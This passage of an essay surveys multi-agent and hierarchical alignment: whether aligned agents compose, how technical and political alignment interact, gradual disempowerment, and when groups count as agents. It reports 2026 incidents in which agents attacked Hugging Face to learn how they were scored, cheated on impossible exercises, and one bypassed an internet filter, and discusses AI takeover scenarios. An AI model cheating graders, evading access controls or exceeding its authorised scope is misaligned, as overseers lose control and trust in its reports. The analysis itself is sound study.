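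Their main example raises a different problem. After an earthquake, four AI agents have to organise medical aid deliveries. One works for a charity that wants aid to go where the need is greatest, two work for governments that put their own citizens first, and one works for a logistics company that wants to keep costs down. All four want the aid to arrive. Suppose an airfield can handle ten flights an hour, but only six if it is overcrowded. Each government's agent books eight slots to be safe, so the airfield is overcrowded and six flights land an hour instead of the ten that could have landed if each had booked five. Both agents did what their principals wanted, without giving in to pressure or breaking an instruction, but the result was bad for both governments.

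So the inference can fail in two ways. First, agents can behave differently because of what other agents say or do, as in the opinion experiment. A stricter definition of individual alignment would deal with this. If an aligned agent must behave well whatever messages it receives, then an agent that a majority can talk into misbehaving was never aligned, and the developer's tests were too narrow. Second, all the agents can behave as their principals wish and still cause harm in combination, as at the airfield. No test of a single agent would reveal this, because no individual agent is at fault.

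Großmann claims more generally that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned parts need not add up to an aligned whole. He cites Anthropic's observation that coordination doesn't arise naturally from either greater intelligence or individual alignment, and work by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations of several agents became both better at achieving their goals and less aligned. He is right as a point of logic, and the airfield example proves it. But one counterexample doesn't show how often the inference from aligned parts to an aligned whole fails. In the opinion experiment, the inference held for many pairs, including renewable energy on Gemma, and conformity made the groups more consistent than their members.

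How often the inference fails in practice will depend on details that developers can partly control, such as how many agents they connect, who can write to whom, and what an agent does when its task turns out to be impossible. Developers can also test one copy of a model under simulated peer pressure with very few resources, but these tests cover only situations that someone thinks to simulate. At OpenAI, the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so a tester would have had little reason to include a message board.

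## Whether alignment problems at different levels can be solved separately

A company that gets its agents to behave well, alone and in groups, still has to deal with a government, which in turn has to deal with voters and other governments. Researchers usually work on one of these relationships and leave the rest to others. This division of labour makes sense only if the solution to one problem doesn't depend much on whether or how the others are solved.

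### Alignment interfaces

In its 2022 announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group introduced the term *alignment interface* for the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its model or a government and the companies it regulates. The group argued that each interface has its own alignment problem. Most researchers work on one of these problems and assume that they are uncoupled or only weakly coupled. Typically, they try to align the first powerful AI with its creators and expect that AI to handle politics well afterwards. The group thought it fairly likely that the problems interact strongly.

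A toy model shows why the strength of the coupling matters. Let x be how persuasive a developer makes its model, and y how freely a government lets automated accounts take part in political debate. The developer, thinking only of its customers, would choose x = 1. The government, thinking only of free speech, would choose y = 1. Departing from these choices has a cost, but persuasive machines in an open debate also do harm, so the total loss is

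(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + 2cxy,

where c is the strength of the coupling. If each side ignores the other, the loss is 2c. If they choose together, both pick 1/(1 + c) and the loss is 2c/(1 + c). At c = 0.05 the two losses are 0.100 and 0.095, so working separately costs almost nothing. At c = 0.5 they are 1.00 and 0.67, and working separately makes the loss half as large again.

One of the group's brief examples was a narrow AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people, which the group expected to interact strongly with politics and geopolitics. If a developer aligned such a system perfectly with a political campaign that pays for it, the campaign might win votes that citizens would not have given on reflection, and the winners would then write the rules for the developer.

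The other example was truthful AI, a proposal to build and govern AI systems so that they don't lie. Somebody has to decide which statements are false, and a government may want that power. A company may lose customers to a rival whose model flatters them. But voters with a truthful assistant could check up on both the government and the company. These connections are plausible, but the group didn't estimate how strong they are.

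Großmann describes a kind of coupling that affects the technical problem itself. AI systems can change the values by which people later judge them, which he calls performative target shift. If years of talking to assistants make people more accepting of AI agency, a model that would have alarmed them at the start may later count as aligned. Predictive policing has a similar loop. When more police patrol a district, they record more crime there, and a program trained on these records sends still more police, even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. A developer who checks a model only against today's values or data will miss such effects.

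### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought the alignment problem between developers and a single AI was by far the hardest and deadliest. This view was also an objection to presenting the interfaces side by side, because voters can eventually replace a bad government, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone.

He also didn't think that skill at the other interfaces would help an engineer train a very intelligent system and make sure it doesn't kill people. He considered it politically unrealistic to get the major governments on board, and said the technical problem would remain even if someone managed it. He thought a team with a technical plan would do best to go ahead and ignore the governments.

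He also objected to how people in AI safety chose their work. Nobody had a plan for the technical problem, he wrote, so people moved to problems that looked less hopeless, such as cooperation inside a laboratory or policy papers that politicians would ignore. They could then look at a neat diagram of interfaces and believe that this work had something to do with the hard problem. In his view, those who understood the difficulty stayed fairly quiet because they didn't know what to say, so those who didn't understand it did most of the talking. He thought governance work could still put the world in a better position to use a technical miracle, provided the people doing it admitted they needed one.

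Part of this objection holds even if the group is right about coupling, because two problems can affect each other and still require different skills. A parliament that cuts a maintenance budget can cause a dam to fail, but an expert on parliaments can't calculate the load on the concrete. For technical researchers, the coupling matters most when politics changes which technical solution is best. For example, a training method that needs a year of testing may be the best option if AI developers aren't racing each other, but useless if they are.

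### The reply from continuity

Kulveit tried to identify the intuition behind the disagreement rather than answer point by point. He thought Yudkowsky saw AI development as a series of jumps, in which a system is either too weak to help with alignment or strong enough to help but lethal by default. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, in which developers could notice the danger approaching and slow down if they got some oversight and some understanding of their networks' internals right.

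Gradual change would also give AI time to transform politics before the decisive period, so a plan that assumes today's politics may not fit by the time someone has to carry it out. It would usually keep any one system from gaining a decisive advantage, because the most powerful AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would resist a takeover. Kulveit therefore considered it implausible and dangerous to rely on one laboratory's AI to settle politics. He thought people would need to align the whole ecosystem of AIs and institutions, and to coordinate against anyone trying to build an unbounded superintelligence. He granted that he would be much more pessimistic, including about his own work, if he believed in sudden jumps.

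One commenter replied that "continuity" lumps together three claims that need not stand or fall together:

- Models that behave very differently are far apart in the space of possible models.
- AI capabilities will grow slowly.
- Developers can build models that are too weak to threaten humanity but strong enough to help sufficiently with alignment.

The commenter is right, because capabilities could grow slowly even if every model clever enough to help is also clever enough to deceive. The coupling claim depends mainly on slow growth, which gives AI and politics time to affect each other. It may hold even without slow growth, since companies that expect a sudden jump can race towards it and do less testing.

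Another commenter, who had reacted to the announcement much as Yudkowsky had, did not think continuity was the real point of disagreement and guessed that Yudkowsky wouldn't either. Someone can expect years of strange politics and still believe that only the technical problem decides whether people survive. Kulveit replied that he had deliberately skipped several steps, which he sketched as a chain of questions. Will companies and states move important parts of their thinking to AI? Will AI systems do much of the alignment work at places like OpenAI? If AI is by then a huge political issue, will outsiders try to influence that work? Does it matter to the technical problem whether 300 or 30,000 people work on it?

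These questions are a better argument than the appeal to intuition because they can be answered by observing events. Someone who answers yes to all of them accepts that politics affects technical work, but can still agree with Yudkowsky that 30,000 people may have no more of a plan than 300.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, develops the coupling claim into a full scenario. It starts from the reasons institutions serve people. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit writes that civilisation is aligned with human beings, to the extent that it is, mostly because they are useful to it. Economies need workers, states need taxpayers, and cultures need people to pass them on.

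AI could remove the need for people one decision at a time. A firm replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, and later lets the software choose suppliers because it chooses better. A rival that keeps people in these jobs has higher costs, so it either does the same or shrinks. People lose both their wages and their say in what firms do.

The state then depends less on its citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep workers healthy, educated and fairly content, but this reason weakens if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. Rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil, are a partial precedent.

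Until now, beliefs that made their followers unproductive, or killed them, have tended to disappear along with those followers. If machines do the work and produce most of what people read and watch, culture loses this constraint, because such beliefs no longer ruin the groups that hold them.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. People with less income have less political influence. A state equipped with AI can shape opinion and make it harder for citizens to organise. Public admiration for machine judgement encourages firms and ministries to hand more decisions to AI. All of this can happen even if no AI seeks power and each one does what its developer intended. Successfully aligning models with their developers may even speed up the process, because reliable AIs are better substitutes for employees.

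Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They think the loss of human influence could be permanent and could plausibly end in extinction, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this mechanism but not the conclusion that all humans would lose power. It argues that if machines do all the work, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. Many people would lose their influence, but it would pass to other people. It guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by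 misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, so people would have to rely more on the state. The critic objected that property already depends entirely on the state. A defender of the paper answered that wages limit the damage when the state fails, because someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might.

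Ownership also preserves people's influence only if what they control grows as fast as the rest of the economy. If people control 99% of an economy and their part grows by 10% a year while the AI-controlled part grows by 30%, AI systems would control half the economy after about 28 years. But one commenter asked why the AI part should grow faster if people with AI advisers can make the same investments. A defender had suggested that AIs inside the most successful companies can copy themselves quickly. This is a weak answer, because the people who own those companies would also profit from the copies.

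The argument about the state is stronger. The critic doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would keep competing until they lost control themselves, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large institutions, whose nominal heads often serve the institution more than they command it. A government's AI systems would have to be aligned with someone or something. If they serve the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving decisions they don't really make. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. The critic asks why the ministers wouldn't notice in time and change the systems' goals.

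Kulveit's historical example is the British tax office, which still collects revenue in the King's name although the King no longer has any real say in it. A commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through fighting rather than quiet drift. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. The example still shows that formal authority can outlast real power.

The dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. For Kulveit, an aligned AI does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. He agrees that the danger would disappear if alignment meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But such an AI would also have solved the problems at the other interfaces, so a critic who relies on this broader meaning has given up the claim that researchers can solve the problems separately. The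 critic is less worried than Kulveit even under the narrow meaning, so agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute.

The critic also built a stronger version of the scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and they benefit from deploying AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. People adopt ideologies that justify what they are doing, think less about the future and prefer assistants that play down the risks. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but doubted that this partial alignment would last. The critic argued that millions of fast AIs working on the problem would either help to solve it or be misaligned enough to make this an ordinary case of AI working against people.

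The critic also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with better AI to help. Kulveit compares reassurances of this kind to a shell game. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes people who hear that automation will weaken workers and reply that the state will redistribute the money. Asked why the state would do so, someone may point to democracy, although voters have just lost much of their bargaining power. This is a fair criticism of anyone who never examines the last safeguard, but it doesn't show that all the safeguards will fail. Commenters on both the paper and Kulveit's essay asked for more concrete scenarios in which the safeguards all fail.

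Even if the critic is right about the end point, the result may be terrible, because for nearly everyone alive now it would hardly matter whether they lost out to machines or to a person who owned them. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay that welcomed the paper, argued that humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled if one billionaire took over and killed almost everyone else, a view another commenter found disgusting.

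### Resistance as another form of coupling

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that all the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* amplify the danger. In the paper's scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He finds this implausible because people have responded to earlier technologies by organising, forming counter-movements and sometimes refusing a technology because someone was pressing it on them.

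People also react to what they expect. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank, because customers who believe it withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause major conflict before any such AI exists, and he calls this possible break a *social singularity*. His historical cases are analogies, as he says, and they don't show how strong the resistance would be. Many past movements could also use strikes, which worked because employers needed the strikers' labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to lose that leverage.

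Jedlička's criticism weakens the prediction of a smooth decline but not the claim that problems at different levels are coupled. If public anger leads a government to ban a training method or take over a laboratory, politics has changed the technical problem, although in this case the feedback works against the spread of AI.

### The pauses and agreements of 2026

The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether the interfaces affect each other. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training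 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the second pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

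These decisions provide little evidence about politics. A company found that its models misbehaved and held them back, which is how the interface between developer and model should work. Such pauses are consistent with Yudkowsky's position, and none of them shows that anyone has learned how to align a superintelligence.

On 25 September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

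The technical failures came before the agreements and probably contributed to them, but some of the political pressure was older. In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), Axios reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The evidence is clearer for influence in the other direction, from competition to technical safety. In February 2026, months before the attack, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with the same model and the same safeguards could therefore pause in one market and continue in another.

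Kulveit's forecast from 2022 also looks accurate so far. AI became a subject of summits and investigations while the strongest systems were still weaker than the rest of the world. These events give much less support to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because agents breaking out of their limits is ordinary misalignment, and the people in charge could still stop them.

Technical alignment might still be solvable on its own. If researchers found a method that kept agents within their authorised scope, it would presumably work whatever agreements governments had signed. Politics and competition would affect whether researchers had time to find such a method and whether every company used it.

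Some of Yudkowsky's allies now rely on politics to gain that time. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, calling for a complete stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Only governments could enforce such a stop on every company, so the demand implies that technical success may depend on political success. The institute still treats alignment as a single problem, and assumes development can resume once it is solved. Großmann rejects this view because he thinks people will have to establish alignment again at each level, from the single model to the group of agents to the society that uses them.

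## When a group of agents counts as one agent

Aligning each level separately, from the single model to the society that uses it, makes sense only for levels that have goals. A company plausibly has goals of its own, but it is less clear that a market does, or several hundred AI agents on a shared message board. Kulveit calls an agent made of other agents a superagent. Many groups of agents are not superagents, so a test is needed to tell which ones are.

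### Group properties without group agency

The average age of the people in a shopping centre is a property of the crowd and not of any single shopper, but it is only an aggregate. Drivers coordinate by all keeping to the right because each is safer doing what the others do. This explains their behaviour without assuming that the traffic as a whole has a goal.

A traffic jam is emergent in a stronger sense. Cars drive forward through it while the jam moves backwards along the road, because drivers at the front pull away as new ones brake at the back. It can persist after every driver who was in it at the start has left. But if the police close the road behind it, the jam dissolves. It doesn't change in any way that would draw in cars from elsewhere, whereas an agent with the goal of continuing to exist would try to counteract the closure.

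### Kulveit's test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a chess computer calculates the currents in its circuits. Someone who takes the *design stance* reads the program and assumes it works as the programmer intended. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* ascribes beliefs and goals to the computer and works out what a rational player would do. For example, they might reason that the computer wants to win and sees an undefended queen, so it will take the queen.

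Kulveit told Filan that he calls a system an agent when it can be described briefly and efficiently in the intentional stance, that is, in terms of beliefs and goals. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical account of the cat. By this test, a group counts as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to the whole predicts its behaviour better, for the effort involved, than describing its members. Hierarchical agency requires the stance to be useful for both the group and its members. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from agents that happen to be together, and offers the test as a working rule.

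Information theory can quantify "short and efficient". Suppose an observer watches an ant colony choose between a good and a poor nest site a hundred times, and the colony takes the good one 95 times. Recording the choices without any theory takes 100 bits, one per choice. An observer who assumes that the colony wants the good site needs to record only the exceptions, which takes about 29 bits, plus a few more to state the goal. A simulation of every ant might predict 98 choices correctly, so the exceptions would take only 14 bits. But listing the positions and states of thousands of ants would take far more than the 15 bits saved.

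The test has a gap, because by the same arithmetic a short description of a traffic jam also beats a description of every driver. The jam's speed and length are enough to predict when it will reach a bridge, and saying that the jam *wants* to move backwards doesn't improve the prediction. So a description with goals should also have to beat the best short description without them. The groups of Gemma agents that returned to renewable energy from every starting point behaved as if they wanted it, but they fail this added requirement because a formula with two numbers predicted the same behavior.

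Describing a system as having a goal becomes useful when the system reaches the same end by different means, because one goal then replaces a long list of separate rules.

### Firms, colonies, markets and a tea society

Kulveit agreed with Claude's suggestion that an ant colony and a corporation pass the test and a random crowd fails it. The corporation is the easier case. An analyst who doesn't know who works in an airline's pricing department can still predict that, if a rival cuts its prices, the airline will respond on the routes they share. If that department closes, another will take over the job. But for a start-up run by its founder, a description of the founder may predict the company's behavior as well as a description of the company does. And if a firm's sales team has promised a feature that its engineers refuse to build, there may temporarily be no good answer to what the firm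 intends.

Treating an ant colony as a single agent with goals often predicts how it will behave around food and nests. For example, the colony finds another path when something blocks the old one. In some species, though, a colony that has laid a strong trail to a poor food source keeps using it after a richer one appears. An observer who assumes the colony wants the best food would expect it to switch, while a simple model of ants following scent correctly predicts that it won't. The intentional stance is therefore useful for colonies within limits, which biologists can find by experiment.

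Ascribing beliefs to a market often works. If a contract that pays a dollar when a party wins the election trades at 70 cents, it's natural to say that the market gives the party a 70% chance, and the price moves with the news much as a person's opinion would. Goals are harder to ascribe. In the 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that even if every consumer maximises a utility function, their total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, including ways that a single utility maximiser's demand never would. Some markets may still behave like a single consumer, but this isn't guaranteed.

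Kulveit uses a university's Tea Appreciation Society as an example of a weak superagent, to show that a superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. Someone who knows only that the society wants to hold tastings can predict that it will book a room and buy tea. But whether it survives the summer may depend on whether its two keenest members graduate, and a description of the members is better for predicting that. The test gives no clear result here, and a yes-or-no answer would probably leave out more than it conveyed.

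The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a harder case. They may have formed a superagent for a few days, but the evidence doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. If the group wanted to learn how its exercises were scored, and believed that a grader would read the transcripts, that would explain why the attack continued after the agents had found a way to work out the answers. It would also explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to spoil their own results, which is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score. But nearly all the attackers were copies of one model. If each copy was inclined to help its peers, an observer could predict much of this behavior by describing one copy and applying that description to all several hundred.

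### A fact about the group or about the observer

A test based on usefulness seems to make agency depend on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every employee of the airline and would not need to ascribe goals to the company. It would be odd if the company stopped being an agent when such an observer appeared.

Dennett answered that this observer would miss a real pattern. The airline would have cut its fares no matter which analyst first noticed the rival's prices, and whether the decision went out by email or in a meeting. A simulation of one course of events doesn't show what these alternatives have in common. On this view, the pattern exists whether or not an observer chooses to use it.

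This is mostly right, provided that the observer first decides what they want to predict, how much accuracy matters and how long a description they will accept. After that, how well the intentional description works for that purpose is a matter of fact. An ant colony can be an agent for someone predicting its nest choices and not for someone tracking a single ant, without contradiction.

One group may also have several good intentional descriptions. *a phylogeny of agents* treats a market, a predictive system and a utility maximiser as different intentional stances that an observer could take towards the same collective. Choosing between them is a matter of convenience if they all predict the same behaviour, but if their predictions differ, for instance about what the group will do after its environment changes, observation can rule some of them out.

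### List and Pettit on group agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than predictive success for a group to count as an agent. For them, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the ability to act on both. It must also keep these states reasonably consistent, since a system that accepts both a claim and its denial can't act sensibly on either. List and Pettit think that some groups meet these conditions and are real agents, and that describing what such a group believes is more than shorthand for describing what its members believe.

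Their main argument starts from a failure of majority voting. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* uses a version from Pettit in which three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, he did if two premises are true: the contract obliged him not to do something, and he did it. Suppose the judges vote as follows.

| | The contract forbade it | He did it | He broke the contract |
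|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In what philosophers call the *discursive dilemma*, each judge is logical, yet a majority accepts the first premise, a majority accepts the second, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The dilemma isn't rare. If each of three judges accepts or rejects each premise by coin toss, it arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time. It may be more likely in a larger group. Suppose 60% of a large assembly accept each premise and the two opinions are independent. Then only 36% accept both, so the assembly will almost certainly endorse the premises and reject the conclusion.

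List and Pettit proved that no clever voting rule removes the problem entirely. For linked propositions like these, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of opinions from the members
- always return a complete and consistent set of group opinions
- give every member equal influence
- settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition.

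A court can avoid the problem by giving up the last condition. If it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, it finds against the defendant even though two of its three judges think he did nothing wrong. If it votes only on the conclusion, it clears him but has no agreed reasons. So two courts whose judges hold identical opinions can reach opposite verdicts. According to List and Pettit, a group that reasons from its own earlier commitments, as the court that votes on premises does, has a view of its own that can't be found by counting its members' views on the same question.

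The argument shows that a group's opinions can differ from its members' opinions, but not that the group is anything more than its members and rules. Anyone who knows the judges' votes and the court's procedure can calculate the verdict. Under Kulveit's test, the court counts as an agent only if that calculation is long and the assumption that the court stands by its earlier rulings predicts the verdict nearly as well.

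Strategic voting is a more serious difficulty. Suppose that the court votes on the premises, and that Judge 2 cares mainly about clearing the defendant. Judge 2 can vote that the contract didn't forbid the act, while believing it did. The first premise then fails by two votes to one, and the defendant goes free, but two of the three judges privately reject the court's official opinion about the contract. An observer who treats the court as a sincere reasoner would expect it to read the contract the same way in the next case, but if Judge 2 has no stake in that case, the court may well reverse itself. A consistent official record is therefore weak evidence of a group mind. One critic of List and Pettit goes further and concludes that social scientists should explain such groups entirely through their members. That is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of committees have members who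 vote honestly or have no reason to do otherwise.

List and Pettit's argument concerns a group's beliefs more than its goals. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes, conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too slowly to agree on complex values. They therefore settle on the simplest goal that everyone can expect everyone else to share, which is to keep the group going. Small groups can hold richer values, as in the notes' example of Kongō Gumi, a Japanese firm that was a fairly small family business for most of its nearly 1,500 years. The conjecture is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Groups that didn't try to survive are mostly gone, so an observer would see many self-preserving organisations whatever their members had agreed on. Large groups can also write their values down, so they don't have to renegotiate them with every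 new member.

### A toy model of collective intent

A reviewer of Kulveit's essay doubted that the hierarchical frame is as important as he thinks, but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents is a single agent. An answer might remove one worry about alignment, because if a person with conflicting parts still counts as one agent, an AI system could serve that agent and ignore the parts. The reviewer then sketched a model they called extremely simplistic.

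An agent picks a decision d from a set D. The world is in one of several possible states w, and a known process G(d, w) gives the probability of each outcome o. An observer may ascribe intent to a decision d* if there is some belief ζ and some utility function u for which d* is the *unique* maximum of

E[u(o)], with w drawn from ζ(d) and o drawn from G(d, w).

The belief ζ(d) can depend on d, so the agent may expect the world to react to its choice. The best decision must be unique because an agent that valued all outcomes equally would find every decision best, and then everything would count as intended. For a group, d is the list of its members' decisions, and everyone outside the group is part of the world.

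Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player's choice can have intent. Player 1 may want the two faces to match, and believe that Player 2 will somehow predict any fixed choice and pick the opposite face. Heads and tails then each have an expected utility of 0, while the toss has ½ and is uniquely best. The same reasoning works for Player 2, who may want the faces to differ.

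The pair has no such reason to toss, because it has no opponent. Two tosses produce each of the four possible outcomes with probability ¼, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four outcomes' utilities. That average can't exceed the highest of the four, which the pair could get for certain by choosing the faces directly. Tossing both coins is therefore never uniquely best, whatever the pair's utility function, so the observer can't ascribe intent to the pair. If both players choose heads instead, a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else makes their joint choice uniquely best, so the pair has collective intent.

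This shows that intent in the parts doesn't add up to intent in the whole, but it is far too broad as a definition of a group agent. Two strangers in different cities who happen to choose heads and tails pass the test, just like a married couple who planned it. The model can rule out collective intent, but confirming it takes other evidence, such as a record of how the pair responds when circumstances change. The result also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If a third player is trying to guess both faces, a united pair may choose a double toss. The reviewer thought that a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents.

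### Cells, tissues and organisms

Some biologists find agents at much lower levels than individual people. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, argues that all intelligence is collective, because every intelligent system consists of parts that solve problems of their own. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) describes how this is supposed to work. A cell senses its surroundings and cooperates with the cells it can detect. These cells form a network that senses a larger region than any one cell can and pursues larger goals, such as maintaining an organ. Organs then form an organism in the same way.

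In 2012, Levin's group reported experiments on tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial parts had started out in abnormal positions. Many of the faces became largely normal as the animals grew, with parts taking unusual paths to their usual places. A fixed programme of movements would have left them displaced. Someone who assumed that the tissue was working towards a normal face would have predicted the repair, which is the kind of success that Kulveit's test requires. The tissue need not have beliefs in any rich sense, since a feedback loop with a target could do the same.

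Levin also applies the idea to cancer. On his account, a cell that loses contact with its neighbours' signals stops working toward the larger group's goals and returns to its own, much older ones. Kulveit similarly describes cancer as a part violating its contract with the whole. This kind of explanation and the usual one, which starts from genetic mutations, could both be partly right.

Taken literally, the claim that every agent consists of agents leads to an infinite regress. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reads Levin more loosely, as saying that agency comes in degrees and that a system with score x consists of parts with a slightly lower score, x − ε. This avoids the regress but is hard to reconcile with how few levels a body has. If a person scores 1 and a molecule 0, with organs, tissues, cells and organelles in between, the average step is 0.2. Some steps must therefore be large.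 For example, a liver is presumably much less of an agent than the person it belongs to.

According to the notes, Richard Ngo suggested a stricter criterion in conversation. A part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. Employees easily meet this condition, but most cells probably don't, even if the tissue they form is good at repairing itself.

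### Bennett's comparison with computers

Bennett asks why living things seem to adapt with less data and energy than current AI systems, which is what he means by calling them more intelligent. He attributes this to where adaptation happens. He describes any system as a stack of layers, where each layer is something the layer below does. In a body, cells make up organs and organs make up an organism, and every layer adapts. In a typical AI system, learning happens near the top, in the model's weights, while the hardware stays as its engineers built it.

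He also distinguishes distributing work from delegating control. A company can spread a calculation over a thousand graphics chips, but a chip removed from the machine does nothing. A cell outside the body keeps pursuing goals as long as it stays alive.

Bennett's theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack, limits how flexible one layer can be in terms of the layer below. He measures a policy by its *weakness*, the number of ways of behaving that it leaves open. Let n be the weakness of the lower layer's policy. Let k be the number of outputs that count as correct in the upper layer's task, and u the largest number of further options that a correct policy there can leave open. Then

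u + k ≤ 2ⁿ.

If the lower layer leaves n options open, each supplies at most one building block to the layer above, so the upper layer has at most n blocks. Everything the upper layer can express is a set of these blocks, so it can express at most 2ⁿ things. That is at most 8 things with three options and 1,024 with ten.

The theorem is sound, but it supports less than Bennett concludes from it. It sets an upper limit on a system's flexibility, so a system well below that limit can become more flexible without any change to the layers beneath it. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a layer that never changes from one that allows very little. A computer's instruction set is static, but it permits a vast number of programs, so the limit it sets is very high. Bennett may be right that fixed hardware makes AI systems inefficient, but the reason would have to be the resources needed to run programs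 on it, which this inequality doesn't measure.

In the same framework, Bennett gives another criterion for a group agent, which is that parts share an identity if at least one policy is correct both for each part and for the whole. Suppose one department of a company can work under rules A, B or C and another under C or D. They share rule C. If management forbids C, no shared policy is left, and the company can continue only by letting a department act independently. Bennett compares this to cancer and argues that designers should therefore remove every constraint that isn't strictly necessary, including unnecessary guardrails in AI regulation.

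OpenAI's agents cheated when given impossible exercises, which is a loose parallel, but they were supposed to work alone, so they had no collective to break away from. A training process that rewards persistence would also explain the cheating. A regulator can't use the framework to identify which guardrails are unnecessary, which is what people disagree about in debates over AI regulation.

The comparison is based on experiments in biology but mostly on analogy for AI. Bennett cites lab-grown neurons that learned the video game Pong from fewer examples than standard reinforcement-learning systems, but he notes that the setup was highly tuned and that the constraints set by people mattered a great deal. He offers his examples from armies and economies as aids to intuition, not evidence. He also limits his claim to today's typical AI systems, and proposes comparing systems that adapt only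 in software with ones whose hardware can adapt too. The experiments show that cells can form a larger agent, but until someone makes that comparison, it remains unclear whether AI systems would benefit from being built that way.

### Whether minds and AI systems have agents as parts

A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked whether he expected the first general AI systems to consist of subagents. Kulveit said he expected them to be composite in much the way a human mind is. The commenter replied that subagents are a poor model of the mind, and one far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. A mind can be described this way, they said, but the description isn't very useful. They expected the same to be true of the first general AI systems, whose components would have different abilities and tendencies but wouldn't be much like agents. Filan also told Kulveit that he wasn't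 sure he accepted the subagent picture of human psychology.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit suggests how an AI system could develop subagents. A model that learns both to help its users and to avoid harm might form parts that track each aim, and these parts would interact and change the model as a whole.

This suggestion gives a reason to look for subagents but no evidence of them. Consider a model that refuses a risky request at first and gives in when the user insists. A helpful subagent may have overruled a cautious one, but a single score that weighs helpfulness against harm predicts the same behaviour more simply, just as the jam's speed and length made it unnecessary to suppose that it had wishes. The subagent description would start to be justified if researchers blocked one way the model expresses caution and found that the same internal component produced caution by another route.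 The "toxic persona" pattern that researchers found in fine-tuned models influences many kinds of answer, but nobody has shown that it does anything like this.

The sceptical view is much weaker for systems in which a developer connects several complete models and gives each its own task and memory. Each model can plan, respond to the others and change its methods when it meets an obstacle, so the intentional stance is already useful for describing it. The open question is whether the group also counts as one agent. An experimenter could investigate this by replacing individual models, or cutting some of the links between them, and observing whether the group still reaches the same goal.

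## What a theory of agents made of agents must explain

Describing both a firm and its employees in terms of beliefs and goals may be useful, but it doesn't explain how the firm's goals and the employees' goals affect each other. Kulveit's theory of hierarchical agency, if someone develops it, would describe that relationship mathematically.

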